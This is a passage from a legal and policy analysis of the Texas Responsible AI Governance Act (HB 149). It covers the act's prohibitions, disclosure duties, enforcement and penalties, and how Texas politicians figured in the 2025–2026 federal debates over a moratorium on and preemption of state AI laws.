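Schwertner's exemptions also may not extend to the disclosure rule. The law excludes universities and hospital districts from its definition of "governmental entity", the term it uses in the scoring and biometric bans. But the disclosure rule applies to a "governmental agency", which the law does not define. A public university might therefore still have to disclose that its admissions chatbot is AI.

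Agencies can also put off a duty in any year for which the legislature has not specifically appropriated money for it, but they must report this and estimate the cost in their next budget request. The Texas Tribune put the bill's cost at $25 million, with 20 new full-time positions, 12 of them in the attorney general's office.

Sen. Tan Parker's SB 1964, which also became law in 2025, deals more directly with how agencies run their own systems. *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI*, written by the free-market group Texas Policy Research while the bill was pending, said the bill would require agencies to keep inventories of their AI tools and follow a code of ethics. Texas therefore kept some preventive paperwork requirements for government after dropping them for companies.

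### Rules for everyone

Four groups of prohibitions apply to private companies and individuals as well as government. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system:

- in a way that intentionally aims to incite self-harm, violence or crime;
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class;
- with the sole intent of impairing someone's rights under the US Constitution.

The law also bars anyone from developing or distributing a system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes, or from intentionally developing or distributing a chatbot that has sexual conversations while posing as a child.

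The "sole intent" test is hard to meet. HB 1709's ban on sexual images risked covering ordinary image generators, but the enacted law may not cover even an app used mainly to make fake nude pictures, because its developer could argue that the app also had a lawful purpose. The ban on impairing constitutional rights probably adds little protection against private companies, since most constitutional rights protect people from the government and the law says it does not expand them.

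The discrimination ban has exceptions for some of the businesses that make the most consequential decisions. It does not apply to insurers subject to insurance laws on unfair discrimination, and federally insured banks are considered compliant if they follow all banking laws. However, the ban covers job applicants more clearly than HB 1709 did, because it protects members of a protected class rather than "consumers".

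Health-care providers have a duty that does not depend on intent. If they use AI in relation to a patient's treatment, they must disclose it no later than the first day of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) reads this as binding private providers. The wording leaves some doubt because it refers back to a disclosure that only government agencies must make. But the Senate put the duty on "the provider" without limiting it to public hospitals, so this is the better reading. Brown overlooked the disclosure duty when he told IAPP that the law's effect on private companies came from prohibitions that require intent.

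The law also changes an existing Texas statute on biometric data, which requires companies to get consent before capturing a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan for commercial use. Having a photo online does not count as consent unless the person in it made it public. But companies can now use biometric data to train AI without following that statute, as long as the system is not used to identify specific people. Ferraro and Saber expect this exception to help companies that train large models.

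### The landlord again, and how the state enforces the law

The enacted law requires almost nothing of the landlord in the earlier example before something goes wrong. The landlord can reject the applicant who scored 41 without telling her that it used AI, explaining the score or hearing an appeal. It does not have to do an impact assessment, and the software firm does not have to send it a High-Risk Report. A city housing authority would probably have to disclose the AI if applicants dealt with the system directly. A landlord with a dozen apartments is now covered too, but only by the prohibitions.

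The applicant can complain through the attorney general's website. The attorney general can then send the landlord a civil investigative demand, a legal order to hand over information. He can ask what the system is for, what data went into it, what its limitations are, and how the landlord measures its performance and monitors it. HB 1709 would have required the companies to write down much of this in advance, but under the enacted law they need to produce it only if the attorney general asks.

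Ferraro and Saber point out that the Texas attorney general can start an investigation after one unsworn complaint, without reasonable suspicion. They advise companies to keep their answers to his potential questions up to date, so a cautious landlord might still write something like an impact assessment. Job applicants may have more trouble starting an investigation, because the complaint system is for "consumers", a term that again excludes people acting in an employment context.

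Suppose the landlord's records prove that it meant the score to screen out one ethnic group. A gap in rejection rates alone would not prove that intent. The attorney general can then notify the landlord of the violation, and the landlord has 60 days to fix it, document the fix and make any necessary policy changes. If it does, the attorney general cannot sue. The applicant cannot sue under this law either, though she may have a claim under housing law.

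Kevin Welch of the digital rights group EFF-Austin told The Texas Tribune that laws that don't allow private lawsuits often end up as "a lot of nice words and sentiments". David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation considered the lack of private lawsuits an advantage because it protected companies from a "litigious hellscape".

If the landlord does nothing, a court can fine it $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. If a state agency licenses the landlord, that agency can also suspend or revoke the license and impose a penalty of up to $100,000, but only after a court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends further action.

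Capriglione told IAPP that each wrongful decision could count as a separate violation, and gave the example of an insurer whose AI wrongly denied coverage to 5,000 homeowners. The fines would then total at least $50 million, or at least $400 million if the violations could not be cured. But the discrimination ban exempts most regulated insurers, and an innocent error would not violate it anyway. A landlord that discriminated on purpose would be a better example.

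Two provisions on defenses seem to be drafting mistakes. The March bill would have protected a company that "discovers and cures" a violation through testing, user feedback or certain other means. The enacted law requires only that the company discover it. Read literally, the law would let a landlord that found intentional discrimination through its own testing leave it in place and escape liability, although a court might resist that reading.

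The law also presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but nothing in the chapter requires it. The phrase makes sense only as a remnant of HB 1709, and it is unclear how the presumption would help a defendant accused of intentional wrongdoing.

### The sandbox, the council and the 2026 timetable

The Texas Department of Information Resources runs the regulatory sandbox. A company can apply to test an AI system for up to 36 months without a license or registration that Texas would normally require, and the department can extend the test for good cause. The company must describe the benefits and risks, explain how it will limit harm, and report every quarter. Any agency that would normally regulate the business must also approve.

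Ferraro and Saber call the sandbox a "shallow safe harbor" because it does not suspend TRAIGA's own disclosure rules and prohibitions. It could be useful to a company whose product would otherwise need a professional license, but a company that already operates lawfully without one has little reason to apply.

The governor chooses three of the council's seven members, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House choose two each. The council studies AI policy, advises lawmakers, trains government employees and looks for signs that technology companies have too much influence over regulation, but it cannot issue orders.

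The law took effect on January 1, 2026, but the attorney general had until September 1 to open the complaint website. He could already enforce the prohibitions, but he could not issue TRAIGA's investigative demands until the site opened, because they depend on a complaint made through it. The law set no deadline for opening the sandbox or appointing the council. The rule on unfunded duties also applies to the website and the sandbox, so their launch could lawfully be delayed if they received no specific funding.

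### Claims about the enacted law

After the final House vote, Capriglione called the bill "the nation's most robust, outcomes-based AI regulatory framework", Pluribus News reported. Colorado's 2024 act, then still due to take effect, required far more of companies. His claim holds only if "outcomes-based" excludes laws like Colorado's, which would leave few laws to compare with the Texas bill. He also told Texas Scorecard that the bill was "probably one of the biggest AI frameworks that any state will pass".

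Lawyers and reporters often called the law "comprehensive" but disagreed on what that meant. Ferraro and Saber counted Texas as the second state with a comprehensive AI law. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) counted it as the third, and IAPP counted it as the fourth state with an AI law that applies across industries. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon put the word in quotation marks in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* and stressed how few obligations companies had.

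The law is "sweeping", as the Pluribus News headline put it, in whom it covers. It applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there, and it defines AI very broadly. But it requires little of a company that has no wrongful intent, no patients and no investigative demand to answer. For that reason, Ferraro and Saber's prediction that many companies would face review and few would face punishment is more convincing than their claim that the law's reach is evidence of "significant regulatory burdens" on private companies.

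The law covers more than government. TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) said the refiled bill's key elements were largely limited to government systems. That was true of most requirements to act, but even the March text banned anyone from building AI to discriminate or incite violence. The enacted law adds the health-care disclosure.

Other descriptions mixed up the versions. The Texas Tribune reported a ten-member council and limits on restricting political content after the Senate had passed a bill with neither. It also gave the maximum fine as $100,000, half the actual amount. NY1 (2025) reported that websites would have to tell users about AI, but the general disclosure rule applied only to government agencies. The unreviewed summary in AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025) said the council would regulate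 AI, which the law specifically forbids.

Mandatory audits and risk categories were part of HB 1709, and no version of HB 149 included them. The libertarian magazine Reason wrongly attributed them to the "original text" of HB 149.

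## How both sides used the Texas law in the federal moratorium debates

In May 2025, while HB 149 was before the Texas Senate, Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium that would stop states from enforcing AI laws like it. Texas Republicans led both sides of the debate that followed. U.S. Sen. Ted Cruz championed the moratorium, while Capriglione and State Sen. Angela Paxton fought it.

### The 2025 proposal and its versions

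House Republicans put the moratorium in the tax and spending package Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" (quoted in Treon, *Federal Budget Bill Threatens Texas AI Regulation Framework*).

Two exceptions to the moratorium matter for Texas. Alvarez (2025) explains that the House version spared criminal laws in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a critical report for the liberal Center for American Progress. The House and Senate versions also allowed laws that "facilitate" AI. Alvarez thought it would be nearly impossible to separate these laws consistently from laws that regulate AI.

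The package could pass the Senate with a simple majority only if its provisions directly affected the budget, so Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband money. Under his version, according to The Texas Tribune, states could use a new $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years. Critics said the wording also endangered all $42.5 billion of BEAD, the federal broadband program. Cruz replied that he was only asking states that "voluntarily seek" the funds to pause their rules, according to The Dallas Express (2025). His version also dropped the exception for criminal laws.

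Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn soon turned against it, saying it could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium, and Cruz voted with the majority, as GovTech's *Senate Drops AI Moratorium From Big Beautiful Bill* reports.

Capriglione called the vote "a huge win for responsible AI". Alvarez also opposed the moratorium, but she thought senators had objected to how it was drafted and the procedure behind it, and that many might still vote to block state AI laws. The next year, Blackburn herself proposed a bill to override some of those laws, which supported Alvarez's view.

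### Who was talking about the Texas law

Defending the enacted law, Capriglione told IAPP that the moratorium was both too vague and too proscriptive and would lead to "thousands of court cases". He added that Congress was a long way from passing a replacement that would protect Texans. He also worried that the moratorium could stop cities from approving data centers. This was a weak example, because a building permit does not regulate an AI system and an approval would help the industry.

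He had opposed the moratorium before Abbott signed HB 149. Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) lists him on June 3 among opponents from Texas, Virginia and Utah. The same day, 260 state lawmakers sent Congress a letter against the moratorium. In the passages IAPP quotes, they praise state laws on consumer transparency, government technology purchases, patients and artists, but do not name a Texas law. The letter is good evidence that state lawmakers wanted to keep their power to regulate AI, but it is not an endorsement of TRAIGA.

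Paxton named the enacted law in her June 30 letter to Texas's U.S. senators, Cruz and John Cornyn. According to the Dallas Express, she wrote that it prohibits using AI for "creating a social credit system, encouraging self-harm, or committing crimes". She left out that the ban on social scoring applies only to government, and that its crime provision covers only AI meant to incite crime, not all criminal uses of AI. She also warned of AI-powered cyberattacks on Texas infrastructure. TRAIGA does little about those, so there she was arguing for leaving states free to pass other laws.

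Cornyn also had concerns about the moratorium because he did not know how it would affect the new Texas law, the Tribune reported. But he was reluctant to have Congress regulate AI.

The moratorium's supporters mostly argued against state laws in general. Cruz compared the proposal to the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes. Alvarez objected that the 1998 law covered one well-defined activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to "end the chaos of 50 different state laws", and Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the tech industry, warned that a fractured system would slow the US in its race with China. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, was most worried about a patchwork of state rules for the most advanced models, which TRAIGA does not single out.

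None of these four named the Texas law or called it European in those remarks. The law would have been a poor example of the patchwork problem, because a company with no wrongful intent has few Texas requirements to reconcile with another state's. Critics had made the charge of European-style regulation mainly against HB 1709, though Reason's *Texas Could Blow Its Shot at Leading the AI Revolution* used the number HB 149 when making it.

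### Whether the moratorium would have voided the law

Robert Brown of Latham & Watkins told IAPP that "there's really no version of this bill that could survive" the moratorium. Treon wrote that the House text would make TRAIGA impossible to enforce. They were right about the law's prohibitions, but other parts of the law could have survived.

| Part of the enacted law | Under the House text | Why |
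|---|---|---|
| Bans on AI meant to incite harm, discriminate or impair constitutional rights | Blocked | They restrict AI and carry only civil penalties, so the criminal-law exception would not help |
| Bans on AI for sexual abuse material and on sexual chatbots posing as children | Blocked | Same reason, though related criminal laws would remain |
| Limits on government social scoring and biometric identification | Probably blocked | They restrict AI, and the text did not exempt a state's rules for its own agencies |
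| Disclosure by agencies and health-care providers | Probably blocked | It is a requirement on the use of AI |
| Permission to train AI on biometric data | Probably allowed | It removes an obstacle to AI |
| Regulatory sandbox | Probably allowed | It waives state rules |
| Advisory council | Probably allowed | It studies and advises but does not regulate |
| Ban on local AI rules | Probably allowed | It removes regulation |

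The last row is in tension with the Texans' case against Congress. Capriglione's law overrides any city or county rule on the use of AI, so Texas legislators were asking Congress to leave them free to regulate AI just after denying their own cities that freedom.

The blocked provisions would have remained law. Alvarez distinguishes preemption, which replaces a state's law with a federal one, from a moratorium, which suspends enforcement for a time. The difference would have mattered little to companies until 2035. It would have mattered more to government agencies, because they could still have chosen to disclose their chatbots and avoid social scoring even though nobody could force them to.

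Paxton's favorite example depended less on TRAIGA than she implied. She said in June that Texas would be unable to enforce its protections against "deepfake AI child pornography". TRAIGA's ban refers to material that already violates two sections of the Texas Penal Code, one on child sexual abuse material and one on sexual deepfakes. TRAIGA adds a civil penalty for developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing such material. Under the House text, Texas could still have prosecuted people under the Penal Code.

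Her warning was more persuasive against Cruz's version, which had no exception for criminal laws. Alvarez thought that version could have blocked a Utah law that expressly extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. It might also have blocked the Texas deepfake offense, but that offense is in the Penal Code, not TRAIGA. TRAIGA's ban on chatbots that pose as children in sexual conversations would have been a better example, since the two offenses the act cites concern images and video.

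In 2025, a federal moratorium would have affected other Texas rules more than TRAIGA, which was not yet in force. Alvarez mentions the state's ban on political deepfakes shortly before elections and a Texas district court's requirement that lawyers certify they have not used AI to fabricate evidence or citations.

### Abbott's signing message

Cruz's version was pending when Abbott signed HB 149 on June 22. In a signing message, Abbott noted that the federal bill would bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years and that states that ignored the ban could lose substantial federal funds. He said he was signing HB 149 because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say". If Congress did prohibit enforcement, state agencies were to do what was necessary to protect the funding.

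In his message, Abbott did not praise the bill or criticize the moratorium. Uncertainty about federal law could just as easily have been a reason for a veto, so the message does not explain why he wanted the law. It does show that he had already decided to take the money if Congress made Texas choose between broadband funding and its progress on AI regulation, as GovTech framed the choice. His instruction might not have settled the matter, however, because he addressed it to "executive agencies", and the power to enforce TRAIGA belongs mainly to a separately elected attorney general.

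### The second attempt and the letter from 16 senators

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding a new moratorium to the annual defense bill. Trump publicly backed a single federal standard, while Republicans circulated new language to block enforcement of state laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

Paxton answered with a second letter to Cruz and Cornyn, this time with 15 other state senators, making a group of nine Republicans and seven Democrats. The Texas Tribune quotes their warning that a moratorium would render Texas's work on child pornography, data privacy, discrimination and Big Tech "moot". Paxton had used almost the same sentence in June.

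The list gives TRAIGA too much credit. The law's main change to privacy rules let companies train AI on biometric data more freely, although it also extended some existing data-security duties to personal data that AI systems collect. Its discrimination ban overlaps with older law. The senators' argument that such protections "do not interfere with legitimate innovation" was better supported, because the law requires little of companies in advance.

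Texas Policy Research's *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws* replied to the letter and called HB 149 a "cautionary example". The group said the bill had begun as an attempt to protect privacy and children and had grown into a "sweeping framework" by the time it passed. In fact, the legislature had narrowed the bill. The group also objected to heavy documentation requirements for developers and deployers, a criticism that fits HB 1709 much better than the enacted law.

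Its cost figures were more solid. Besides the $25 million for the first two years, it cited official estimates of about $10 million a year afterward, including $4 million a year for the attorney general to hire outside AI experts. These costs are a reasonable objection for someone who wants a smaller state government, but they don't show that Texas had made it harder for companies to operate in several states, which was the group's reason for wanting a federal pause.

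### The executive order and what agencies did with it

Congress did not pass the moratorium, and on December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, with Cruz beside him. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and it required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband money.

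The Tribune reported that the order might bring Texas into conflict with Washington. The Tribune also wrongly listed a ban on restricting political content among the law's provisions, though that ban had been deleted from the bill. The order names only Colorado's act, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape*.

David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation and Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, who had disagreed about private lawsuits, both thought the Texas law might escape Trump's AI order. In Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026), they pointed to the order's exemptions for state laws on child safety and on government use of AI. These exemptions would cover the Texas law's bans on sexual material involving children and most of its rules for agencies, but would not obviously cover its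 discrimination ban or its requirement that health-care providers disclose AI use.

Dunmoyer also argued that the ban on social scoring fit the administration's opposition to "viewpoint discrimination", but scoring people is different from suppressing their opinions. He was more convincing when he said that Texas penalizes intended harms and doesn't make companies "check these boxes before you operate". The order criticized Colorado for a standard based on disparate impact, whereas under the Texas law disparate impact alone does not prove discrimination. The health-care disclosure requirement seems more exposed, since Baker Botts says Commerce was to look for laws that compel disclosures in ways that may violate the First Amendment.

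The money at risk was probably less than the Tribune's figure of up to $3.3 billion, which was the state's full broadband allocation. Mondaq's *Executive order on AI policy sets up likely litigations* notes that the broadband condition applied only to "non-deployment" funds, those not used to build networks. Texas already had approval for $1.27 billion in deployment funds, which would leave about $2 billion. The condition did not cover the money for connecting rural communities, although Dunmoyer feared Texas would have to choose between those connections and its AI law.

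Commerce missed its deadline of March 11, 2026. In April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the list, the broadband conditions and a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission were overdue. The list had still not appeared by June 22, according to WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* mistakenly says that Commerce published it on the deadline.

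The Justice Department set up its task force, and its first case was against Colorado. The AI company xAI sued to block the Colorado act on April 9, and the department joined the suit two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. In July a federal proposal again singled out the Colorado act, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, even though Colorado had already repealed it.

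Two members of Congress also suggested targets in a February letter to Commerce. Evans (2026), a Colorado Republican, and Rep. Nick Langworthy of New York asked it to list the Colorado act, New York's law on advanced AI models and a New York City ordinance on hiring software. The omission of Texas means little because they were writing about their own states. Their objection to rules based on disparate impact would not apply to TRAIGA.

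Welch thought politics would also protect Texas, because the administration was more likely to punish states it saw as Democratic. But in February the White House told Republican-led Utah that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans from developers of the largest models. The administration seems to have cared about what a law required as well as which party had passed it, and Texas was relatively safe on both counts.

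Paxton had worried that the order would discourage legislatures from acting. Dunmoyer said Texas lawmakers did want to "wait and see", though they had no regular session in 2026. Elsewhere the order had less effect. In June, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI, usually with more targeted laws than the broad bills they had tried before.

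### The preemption bills of 2026

In March, the White House sent Congress a four-page outline calling for overriding state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Several bills and drafts followed, and their effects on Texas would have varied widely.

Blackburn's draft would override state laws that conflict with it. A bill by Sens. Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would have a federal AI center develop voluntary practices. WLF argues that this bill could displace state laws by implication, which seems doubtful because the practices would be voluntary.

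In June, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that this was too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI.

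Most of TRAIGA would survive the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which leaves states free to regulate how people distribute and use AI. Texas could still penalize a landlord for using a tenant score with intent to discriminate, and doctors would still have to tell patients about AI. But Texas might lose the power to penalize the firm that developed the score.

The latest Senate draft could be a greater threat to TRAIGA. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. Whether TRAIGA survived would depend on how broadly they wrote the override. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that month that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do so quickly.

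### Texas as a model for Congress

In *AI Guardrails Can Be Pro-Innovation*, Frank Corte (2026), a Republican who served in the Texas House until 2011, argues that TRAIGA protects rights and privacy without holding back innovation, and that Congress should copy this balance. As evidence, he cites the state's more than 400 data centers, expected growth in AI jobs, and $3.5 billion in state and local tax revenue from the AI sector in 2023. The 2023 figure cannot show the law's effect, because TRAIGA took effect in 2026, and most of the data centers were probably built or planned before the law took effect.

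Corte also wants federal limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the two uses at issue in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. TRAIGA would be a poor starting point for either limit. It has no rule on weapons, and it restricts biometric identification by state and local government only when gathering the data would violate someone's existing rights.

Some lawyers and analysts share his view of the law. Bloomberg Law's *New Texas AI Law Seeks to Balance Safety, Innovation* (2026) presents it as a possible regulatory model, and Ferraro and Saber call it "something of a middle path" that other jurisdictions might follow. But no member of Congress appears to have proposed it as the national standard, and none of the 2026 bills described above relies mainly on bans that require intent. Even Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, took another approach.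 His June bill would make developers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to KTBB's *Rep. Moran introduces AI bill*.

Alvarez's proposals explain why many opponents of the moratorium would not accept the Texas law as a substitute for state powers. She wants Congress to ban the most dangerous uses of AI, set safeguards for other high-risk uses, and let states go further. TRAIGA has a short list of bans, but Capriglione removed the high-risk safeguards when he replaced HB 1709. If Congress adopted the same rules and barred states from adding to them, the rules would still not give the rejected tenant a right to learn that she lost the apartment because of a score of 41, and states could not create that right themselves.
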